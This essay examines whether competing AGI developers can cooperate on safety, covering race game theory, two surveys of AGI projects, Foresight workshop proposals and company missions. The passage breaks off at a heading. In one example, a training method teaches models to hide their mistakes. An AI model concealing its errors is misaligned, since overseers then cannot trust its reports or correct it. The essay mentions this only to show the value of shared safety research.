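# Can rival AGI developers cooperate on safety? Shared goals, location and links between projects

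## What safety cooperation between AGI developers would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people do. Most AI has been narrower. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could beat Garry Kasparov but do almost nothing besides play chess. Several companies are competing to build AGI, and some of them warn that it could do great harm if someone misuses it or its makers lose control of it. Safety cooperation is any arrangement between these rivals to reduce that risk, from sharing research findings to limiting development together.

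In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, tried to list every project working towards AGI. A project could be anything from one hobbyist to a large company. GCRI published the results in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Both times the researchers concluded that the projects had much potential to cooperate on safety. Whether that is true now depends mostly on the frontier developers, a far smaller group.

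### The frontier developers in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Because that limit keeps moving, lawmakers have defined it by the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 operations in European Union law and 10^26 in California and New York law.

The strongest models on public release come from three American companies: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). All three keep these models closed, so customers can use them but cannot download them. Close behind are the developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, all Chinese, and the American company Meta. In a capability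 ranking of 1 September 2026 that appears in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models held the top four places and open-weight models the next four, with an average lag of about four months. By 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, allows for a somewhat wider gap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. The race is close on either estimate, which makes cooperation harder.

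### Careful or fast: the collective action problem

In most industries, a company that sells unsafe products can expect to lose customers, lose lawsuits and attract regulators' attention. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer could pay.

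Competition makes AGI development less safe if being first is worth a lot. Safety testing takes time and money, so a developer that cuts it moves ahead, and its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs, though all would prefer that none did. This race to the bottom leaves the developers in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

A small game between two developers, A and B, shows the structure of the problem. Each chooses to be careful (test thoroughly and release later) or fast. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

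| What they choose | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Stag hunt (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A careful, B fast | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both fast | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or go fast. If B is careful, A gets 3 points for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 for being careful and 1 for going fast. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both go fast and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Even if B promises to be careful and A believes it completely, A would still get one more point by going fast.

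The stag hunt differs only in the reward for going fast against a careful rival, which is 2 instead of 4. The reward might be this low if a developer thought that its own hurried AGI would probably endanger everyone, itself included. A now prefers care if B is careful and speed if B is fast, so there are two stable outcomes, a good one in which both are careful and a bad one in which both are fast. A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B being careful. Care is worth 3*p* to A and speed is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so care is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half.

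This difference determines what kind of remedy could work. In a stag hunt, information may be enough, because inspections, openness about plans or a good track record can push *p* past one half. In a prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, because speed is worth 3*p* + 1 and care only 3*p*, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on any developer that goes fast while the other is careful would turn the 4 into a 2 and the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, but the developers would still need to trust each other. A penalty of 2 on going fast in all circumstances would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

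Developers also face this choice more than once. Suppose A expects that if it goes fast once, B will go fast in every later round. Going fast then gains A one point now but loses it two points in each later round, so on these numbers A does at least as well by taking care if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Askell and colleagues note that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt, but that it may not help if AI advances so quickly that the contest is effectively a single round. That worry has become less theoretical since 2019. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

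Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a quantity in the game:

- a high *p*, that is, trust that the other will be careful
- a large shared gain when both are careful
- a small loss for a developer that is careful alone
- a small gain for a developer that goes fast alone
- a bad outcome for both when both go fast

A close race discourages safety cooperation because a small increase in speed can change who leads, so each developer has more to gain from going fast alone.

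The game leaves out that care comes in degrees, that a developer can underinvest in safety without meaning to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it has. It also assumes that being first is valuable. In many markets latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research, and if that turned out to be true of AI, developers would be under less pressure to cut corners. Formal race models relax some of these simplifications, but most of the disagreement about cooperation is over which column of the table the developers are in.

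### Five forms of cooperation, from cheap to costly

Developers who cooperate on safety agree not to gain an advantage by cutting back on it, but they still compete on everything else. How much they give up varies greatly with the form of cooperation.

Sharing findings is the easiest form of cooperation. For example, a company that discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes can publish the result so that others can avoid the method. The main drawback is that a finding may reveal something about how the company trains its models. Such sharing is part of what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt published safety techniques, and recruits and customers press them to match each other's good practices.

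Developers can go further and run joint evaluations, in which one developer tests another's model and they share the results. OpenAI might, for example, give Anthropic's safety staff two weeks with an unreleased model to see whether they could get it to deceive its users. OpenAI would learn about faults that its own staff had missed, but a competitor would see the model and its weaknesses before release.

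Common standards are a greater burden on a developer, because if its model fails the agreed test, it has to hold the model back while rivals go on selling theirs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler (2026) reported in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Older precedents include the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

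Limits on pace restrict what developers compete over. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Anthropic took such a step alone when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The delay would become cooperation if OpenAI and Google agreed to one of the same length. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months.

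The most demanding form of cooperation is a verified pause, because participants would have to give up progress and let others check on them. In a coordinated pause, several developers agree to stop specified work under specified conditions. Verification means checking that the others keep the agreement without relying on their word. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a version for countries. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

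This order is only approximate, since a strict standard could easily burden a developer more than a short delay. It is also unclear how far along the list developers need to go. Amodei regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown by American companies alone would end too early. If Lifland is right, every form of cooperation less demanding than a long slowdown could succeed and still leave most of the danger.

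The table also applies more to some forms of cooperation than to others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, in which they diverge. Sharing safety findings is close to a coordination problem, because publishing a finding usually slows a developer down very little. Limits on pace are meant to restrain the race itself. So a long record of shared safety research is fairly weak evidence that the same companies would slow down together.

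### The three-part claim

Fitzgerald and colleagues saw "much potential for projects to cooperate on safety issues" for three reasons, which GCRI had already published in 2017. First, the projects partly agreed on goals, since most of those with a stated goal aimed to benefit humanity, advance knowledge, or both. Second, they were concentrated in the United States and allied countries. Third, many were linked through staff, owners, investors, suppliers, shared research or shared technology. Each reason needs further argument to support the conclusion that projects could cooperate on safety.

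A developer has less reason to race if a rival's success would serve the same goals. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the payoff for winning by speed would fall from 4, and the payoff for losing by care would rise from 0. If they reached 2.5 and 1.5, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But shared goals only have this effect if a developer believes that its rival is sincere and competent to build AGI safely. A developer that shares the goal of benefiting humanity, but thinks that it alone can be trusted with AGI, still has a strong motive to win. Fitzgerald and colleagues also concede that public statements may hide disagreement about what benefiting humanity would involve.

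Location matters because governments can apply one set of rules to most developers if those developers fall under one legal system, or a few friendly ones. Governments can also impose the penalties needed to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Informal coordination is easier too. This argument holds only if governments want to act and antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, permits agreements on safety. The developers outside these legal systems must also be too few or too far behind to matter. That last condition looks doubtful, because open-weight models are three or four months behind the frontier and most of their leading developers are in China.

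Links between projects are supposed to help developers cooperate by building trust. People who have worked together, or who answer to the same owner, can better judge whether the other side is being careful, which raises *p*. Fitzgerald and colleagues read the links as a sign of a community working towards a common goal. But a researcher who changes employers may bring know-how that makes the race closer, and an investor with shares in two developers may want both to hurry. Even when links build trust, trust is enough only if the developers are in something like a stag hunt.

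Charters, policies and legal filings show what developers say they want, although goals are easy to state. Records of ownership, supply deals and staff moves show which links exist. Antitrust law and the reach of national regulators determine how much location matters. None of this shows whether cooperation follows, and the surveys didn't measure that either. They inferred the potential for cooperation from the features of the projects. Game theory and role-play exercises test that inference under conditions that researchers can vary. The most direct evidence is what rival developers have done together. The attempts in 2026 to agree on a slower pace deserve particular weight, because slowing down is a large sacrifice for a company.

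## Two surveys of AGI projects and what they concluded

Seth Baum, who directs GCRI, compiled the 2017 survey to find out who was trying to build AGI. Researchers had already written a lot about the dangers of an AGI race. But as Baum put it in a letter that de Neufville published in GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2017), that work was "largely disconnected from the actual state of affairs". Much of it assumed that the projects would compete.

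### How the researchers found and described the projects

Baum found 45 projects by searching 11 earlier survey papers on the technical side of AGI, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the same kinds of source, plus suggestions from readers, the company database Crunchbase, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper or a website update, even if it had since closed. The 2020 list therefore includes Uber's AI lab, which Uber shut down that year.

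Most of the increase from 45 to 72 came from better searching. Of the 72 projects, 33 were on Baum's list and 39 were new, but 24 of those 39 had already been active in 2017. The researchers found 26 of the 39 through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions. With the old methods alone, they would have listed 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017. They therefore revised the 2017 total to 70.

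They also had to decide which research counted as work on AGI. Their most consequential rule was that a group working only on deep learning counted only if it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is the technique behind today's language models. They adopted the rule mainly because there were too many deep-learning groups to examine one at a time, and these would have dominated the list. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to AGI. Because of this rule, many of the listed projects belong to other traditions, such as brain simulation and cognitive architectures (computer models of how a whole mind is organised).

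For each project the researchers recorded seven attributes:

- the type of institution: academic, government, non-profit, private company, publicly traded company, or none
- whether the project's code was available online, on request or not at all
- any connection to a military, including grants for basic research
- the country that the project's leaders worked from, plus any partner countries
- the goals that the project stated for its AGI
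- its engagement with AGI safety
- its size, from small (about five full-time staff or fewer) to large (about 50 or more)

The categories for goals and safety matter most here. A project was "humanitarian" if it said it was building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, and "intellectualist" if it said it wanted to advance knowledge or to build AGI as an intellectual achievement. The other possible goals were profit, animal welfare, the natural environment, and "transhumanism", which here means benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. On safety, a project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe, "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem but had no such efforts, and "dismissive" if it called the concerns mistaken.

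The researchers used only public papers, websites and press coverage. They recorded a goal only if the project or its staff had stated it explicitly, so they did not assume that a company wanted profit just because it was a company. They still had to interpret a lot of loosely worded text, and they warn that other people might classify the same projects differently.

### What they counted

The table compares Baum's original list, the revised list for 2017 and the list for 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified all three by their 2020 rules. A project could have more than one goal.

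| | Original 2017 list | Revised 2017 list | 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit goal | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No stated goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
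| Moderate on safety | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Position on safety unknown | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns show how the field actually changed between 2017 and 2020. There were fewer academic projects, often because a project's leader had moved on or retired, and more private companies. Otherwise the field changed little.

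The United States led 32 of the 72 projects, and 13 of those were in California. China led five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India led two, and most of the rest were the only project in their country.

The projects ranged in size from one person working part-time as a hobby to more than 100 full-time staff. The four large projects were OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's London-based AGI company) and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

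### From the counts to the hope of cooperation

Both surveys found that most projects had no visible safety work, and the researchers worried that companies might put profit ahead of the public interest. The researchers still hoped that the projects could cooperate. Their reasoning drew on a mathematical race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger grows when there are more projects, when each strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and when the projects are similar in ability.

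Fitzgerald and colleagues expected projects with different goals to prefer their own AGI more strongly, so the partial agreement on goals was good news. The model's other two factors, the number of projects and their ability, gave less cause for hope. Seventy-two is a lot of projects, and the researchers themselves cite the model's finding that more projects make the race riskier. They add that other research on collective action is mixed. Small groups tend to do better when members must watch each other, and large groups when they must pool resources. Their method could not measure ability, so they recorded size as a rough substitute. The optimism therefore rests mainly on the goals, plus location and links, which are not part of the model.

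Within the 2020 survey, the claim is also stronger in the summary than in the main text. In the summary, Fitzgerald and colleagues found "much potential" for cooperation and wrote that "many" projects had links. In the main text, where their more cautious wording fits the data better, they found "some" links and a "modest" consensus on goals, and concluded that a dangerous race "may be avoidable".

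### Did the projects share a goal?

The "partial consensus" covers two goals, held largely by different groups. Of the 54 projects that stated a goal, 38 stated a humanitarian one, which looks like substantial agreement, but humanitarian goals came mostly from companies (26 of 45) and intellectualist ones from universities (12 of 15).

These goals can conflict, particularly over safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that a project motivated by knowledge is more likely to see AGI as worth building for its own sake and to pay little attention to the dangers. Their figures are consistent with this, though the numbers are small. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 were active or moderate on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectualist goals. Treating both groups as one consensus overstates how much they agreed on.

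It is also unclear how many of the stated goals were sincere. Only three projects said they wanted profit, although 45 were in for-profit companies. A few companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal, and others may have seen sales as a way to fund something nobler. Still, the researchers think the true number seeking profit may be higher, and they allow that some projects may "recklessly pursue self-interested goals" behind a responsible front. A company that intended to race would have every reason to describe its aims in the same way as one that didn't. In the game above, such statements should therefore hardly change *p*, the probability that a rival will be careful.

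The standard for a humanitarian goal was also low. Graphen, a company founded in New York that sells AI to businesses, qualified by saying that it wanted to use AI to "make an impact in real life".

 Prome, a small AI firm, qualified with "we want to push humanity forward".

Even sincerely humanitarian projects may have different goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of one project seeking prosperity and another seeking freedom or happiness. Two of the projects they classed as humanitarian differ more sharply. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robotics company, aimed to build robots that could "autonomously perform most economically valuable work", while Susaro, a small American company, wanted to advance human welfare "without making humans redundant".

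For safety cooperation, agreement about the danger probably matters more than agreement about the goal. Jeffrey Hawkins of the AI company Numenta had a humanitarian goal but said, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." Someone who believes that has no reason to accept a delay for safety, even if they sincerely want to help people. Four projects openly dismissed the danger and 38 had no known position, so more than half of the projects showed no public sign of concern about safety.

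Even the count of 18 "active" projects is generous, because the researchers included projects that did some safety work but also rejected the usual concerns. Susaro is one of the 18, although its leader had called a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios "logically incoherent".

Published statements could also understate how many goals and concerns the projects shared. Fitzgerald and colleagues think this quite likely, since the same researchers, funders and institutions turn up across the field. They suggest interviews to find out.

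### How concentrated was the field?

The evidence that projects were concentrated in a few countries was strongest for the biggest ones. Of the six with more than about 30 staff or comparable resources, three were in the United States, two in Switzerland and one in the United Kingdom. A handful of friendly governments could have regulated all six.

The researchers also saw little sign of a race between governments. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through grants for basic research, and none appeared to be part of a strategic military programme. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a secret government AGI programme.

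Fitzgerald and colleagues are less convincing on relations between the United States and China. Nine projects had a presence in China, and six of these also had one in the United States. They took this to suggest a relationship "more cooperative than competitive". But they counted a country as a partner even if a project only had an office there. The AI lab of the Chinese company Tencent counted as a partnership with the United States because it had an office in Seattle. AIBrain, an American-led company, had expanded to Shenzhen. Companies open foreign offices to hire people and find customers, and they can do that while competing with local firms.

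The count of Chinese projects is also one of the less reliable numbers, because the researchers searched only in English and say they probably missed projects that work in other languages. Baum warned in 2017 that although the projects in China were all small, some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly. Of the 72 projects, 33 had put at least some of their code online, where people in any country could build on it. Both surveys treat this as a complication for policy, and it weakens the argument from location much as open-weight models do now.

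### How strong were the links?

Fitzgerald and colleagues did not count the links between projects. They gave examples:

- DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on AGI safety research.
- OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI both had ties to Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.
- Marcus Hutter, who led AIXI, a mathematical theory of general intelligence, was on leave at DeepMind.
- Patrick Hammer, who had worked on the reasoning system NARS, created a related project called ANSNA.
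- Paul Rosenbloom led Sigma, a cognitive architecture, and had earlier helped lead another, Soar.
- Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology.
- Henry Markram initiated both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.
- The China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence both belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Animats, which modelled AGI on animal intelligence, collaborated with the Swiss company NNAISENSE.
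- The cognitive architectures ACT-R and Leabra had once come together in a joint project called SAL.

These connections are real, but few are evidence that rivals will cooperate. Three of the ten pairs had the same founder, leader or parent organisation. Goertzel, for example, faced no competitive pressure against sharing technology between his own projects. The SAL project and Rosenbloom's work on Soar had already ended. Most of the other connections were between small research projects that had little commercial reason to compete.

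The link between DeepMind and OpenAI is by far the most relevant, because it joined two of the four largest projects, under different owners, and is the only one on the list that concerned safety. But the evidence that it was still active in 2020 is weak. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that the companies "continue to collaborate", but their entries on both companies cite an OpenAI blog post from 2017 as evidence.

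Fitzgerald and colleagues also found that the newly identified projects tended to have fewer links, making the field less connected than it had seemed in 2017. Academic projects, among which staff links were relatively common, were in decline. Most of the new projects kept their code private, which the researchers suggested might indicate "a more competitive and less cooperative" field. Their online summary nevertheless described the three reasons for hope as unchanged since 2017, which is a little surprising. But most of the new projects were tiny, and a few dozen unconnected hobbyists and start-ups may not have mattered much.

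### Equal counting and the missing deep-learning groups

That defence raises a wider problem with the surveys, which give a hobby project the same weight as DeepMind. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a review for donors that covered research from 2017, praised Baum's survey but said it should distinguish projects by capacity and credibility, since DeepMind seemed dramatically more capable than many of the small groups on the list.

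Giving more weight to the leading projects would have made the case for cooperation look stronger in 2020, because all three reasons applied more clearly to DeepMind and OpenAI than to the average project. Both stated humanitarian goals and were active on safety, their headquarters were in allied countries, and they had done safety research together.

But they were also the two large projects most alike in what they were building, and in Armstrong's model a race is more dangerous when the competitors have similar ability. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised this risk and left measuring ability to future research. So the surveys could show that the two companies had some things in common, but not whether those things would outweigh the incentive to get ahead.

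The deep-learning rule was a bigger problem. The list included OpenAI and DeepMind because they openly said they wanted AGI. It left out Google Brain, another AI group at Google, as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", even though Google Brain researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI. A careful search for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, found none.

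This was a defensible choice in 2020, when it was unclear which approach would work. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look "substantially different", with major consequences for ethics, risk and policy. Deep learning did come to lead the field. *New Survey*, a later survey of expert opinion by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), used "AGI labs" to mean primarily OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also included Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research, such as training very large general-purpose models. Under the 2020 rule, that research would not have qualified them without a stated aim of building AGI.

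The 2020 list overlaps little with today's leading AI developers. It includes OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and a project of Facebook, now Meta. The researchers found no AGI project at Alibaba, now a leading developer of open-weight models. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet. Most of the 72 projects, including two of the four largest, were pursuing approaches that have not produced today's leading models.

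The surveys are reasonable evidence about the people who called themselves AGI researchers at the time, but weak evidence about today's leading companies, because they excluded deep-learning groups and nobody had checked whether those groups shared the same goals, locations or links. The three reasons might still hold for today's developers, but we would need evidence about those developers to show it.

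### What the Foresight workshops proposed

While GCRI was counting AGI projects, the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes beneficial technologies, was holding annual meetings on AGI strategy for safety researchers, policy specialists and staff from some of the rival projects. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017), a report on that year's meeting, named cooperation in the run-up to AGI as one of three high-risk topics, alongside cyber security and near-term AI problems. The participants mainly wanted to start a conversation and did not try to reach a consensus.

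The 2018 meeting included Baum and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In their report on the meeting, *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues took Baum's findings to suggest a "relatively cooperative" field. They recommended that developers begin with concrete, low-stakes issues to create precedents and working arrangements for harder cases. They also proposed shared benchmarks and curricula, and advised companies to signal cooperation through public statements and joint research.

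Duettmann and colleagues were not especially confident that this would be enough. They thought an AGI race might be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race, because companies could expect to profit from AGI and outsiders would struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work. Satellites can photograph a missile site, but there may be no equivalent way to monitor AI software. They also doubted that the wish to benefit humanity would motivate everyone, which challenges the argument from shared goals.

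By 2019 the proposals were more specific. In *Artificial General Intelligence: Toward Cooperation*, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues described a plan by the researcher Brian Tse for partnerships between Chinese and foreign labs, along with industry consortia and networks of experts. Tse thought that technical exchanges about reducing risk could continue even while governments were at odds. The worry was that a well-meant exchange might help the other country in ways that harmed national security. No mechanism for such cooperation existed at the time.

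The participants also discussed when developers should withhold research. OpenAI had recently declined to publish its full GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Their suggestions included delayed or partial publication, requiring research papers to have a section on unintended consequences, and a panel of experts to look for possible harms before release. They saw a risk that companies would use social responsibility as an excuse to keep valuable work secret.

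## What the companies' own documents say about goals and rivals

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified each project's goals from its public statements. By the same method, the five leading American-owned developers agree slightly more than the 72 projects did in 2020. OpenAI stated its mission in its 2018 Charter. Anthropic gives its legal purpose on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before first selling shares to the public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a similar statement by Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Meta's aim in a 2025 letter, and Elon Musk announced xAI's aim when he launched the company in 2023. xAI is now SpaceXAI, part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

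| Developer | Stated aim | Corporate form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation |
| Anthropic | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Ensure that AI benefits everyone and helps solve humanity's biggest challenges | Division of Google, whose parent is the listed company Alphabet |
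| Meta | Bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone | Listed company in which Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
| SpaceXAI | Understand the universe | Part of SpaceX |

Under the survey's rules, the first four would count as humanitarian and SpaceXAI as intellectualist. But the agreement is as loose as it was in 2020. Zuckerberg wants each person to have a superintelligence that serves their own goals, whereas Anthropic could fulfil its stated purpose even if it kept its strongest models from most people.

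Companies can also reword their missions. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in OpenAI's tax filings and finds that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. I don't think the missing word proves much, since the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter didn't contain it either, although the next sentence promised "safe and beneficial AGI".

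A company's legal form can give its mission somewhat more force. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. Its directors can therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety, but they don't have to. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove most of the directors. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, whether Anthropic keeps its promises depends heavily on what a few people want.

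### Disagreements about danger, weights and power

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement with Amodei and Hassabis saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Zuckerberg and Musk did not sign it.

It is less clear how likely each of them thinks a catastrophe is. Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In *Our principles* (2026), Altman gives no figure and writes that the future "won't be all bad or all good". He discusses engineered pathogens and cyberattacks, but not extinction.

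These differences could determine which game a developer thinks it is in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, going fast against a careful rival was worth 4, and mutual care was worth 3. Suppose that going fast carries a probability *r* of catastrophe, that care removes this risk, and that catastrophe is worth 0, the same as losing. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 4(1 − *r*), so care is the better choice only when *r* exceeds 25%. If catastrophe is much worse than losing, say −10, going fast is worth 4 − 14*r*, and care is better once *r* exceeds about 7%. In that case, two developers with the same mission could make opposite choices if one thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 1%.

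The companies also differ on whether to publish their models' trained parameters, or weights. Altman now calls OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", though it led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing models step by step so that society could adapt. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic treats theft of weights as a route to catastrophe. For the most capable models, it recommends that developers protect their weights even against the best-resourced states, which would rule out publishing them. Meta has built much of its AI strategy on open weights, although Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. A common standard on Anthropic's terms would restrict Meta more than Anthropic, which already keeps its models closed.

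Altman and Amodei both fear that AI could concentrate power, but they propose different remedies. Altman wants to prevent a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence, and the main remedy in *Our principles* is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI. Euronews (2026) quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to the "ring of power" and argues that no one should have the ring. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI could help someone, possibly a government, seize power suddenly. Yet Amodei also wants governments to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. To limit abuse, the proposal would restrict this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

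These positions overlap. Altman accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for resilience, and he wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. But a company that sees wide access as protection against tyranny will believe that delaying a release reduces safety as well as revenue. That makes it harder to agree on when a delay is worthwhile.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

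OpenAI's Charter contains the boldest promise about rivals. OpenAI was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be that the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

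If rivals believed this promise, it would give them a reason to be careful. A careful developer that got close to AGI could expect OpenAI's help, while a reckless one would still have OpenAI as a competitor. But OpenAI left most of the important terms open:

- It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but didn't say who would measure this or whether physical work counted.
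- It didn't say whose values a "value-aligned" project should share, or which practices would make a project "safety-conscious".
- It didn't say who would estimate the chance of success.
- "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers.

The condition that the other project must be close to AGI "before we do" is particularly hard to apply in a close race. Amodei wrote in 2026 that if current trends continued for another year or two, we would probably get "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Suppose this led OpenAI to give Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would then meet the typical trigger. But OpenAI might give itself a 60% chance too, and conclude that nobody was ahead of it. If Google DeepMind also had a 60% chance, OpenAI would have to decide which rival to help against the other.

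OpenAI used to present the clause as a serious constraint. Its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since abandoned the cap.

The clause was still formally in place in June 2026, when the Charter on OpenAI's website contained it. Altman had left it out of *Our principles* two months earlier, and Euronews took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The evidence doesn't establish that, because Altman neither repealed the clause nor mentioned the Charter. His silence is hard to interpret because he also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. The closest replacement is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety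 problems before going further.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. One likely reason is that its terms are vague. OpenAI also has no obvious reason to think that a rival is clearly ahead. Only OpenAI can trigger the clause, and it would have to judge a competitor worthy of help just when winning looked most valuable. The rival would also have to accept the help, since the Charter refers to agreements. More recently, OpenAI has emphasised slowing down together. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention to pace AI development. OpenAI would give up less this way than under the Charter, because its rivals would have to slow down too.

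### What the safety policies make conditional on rivals

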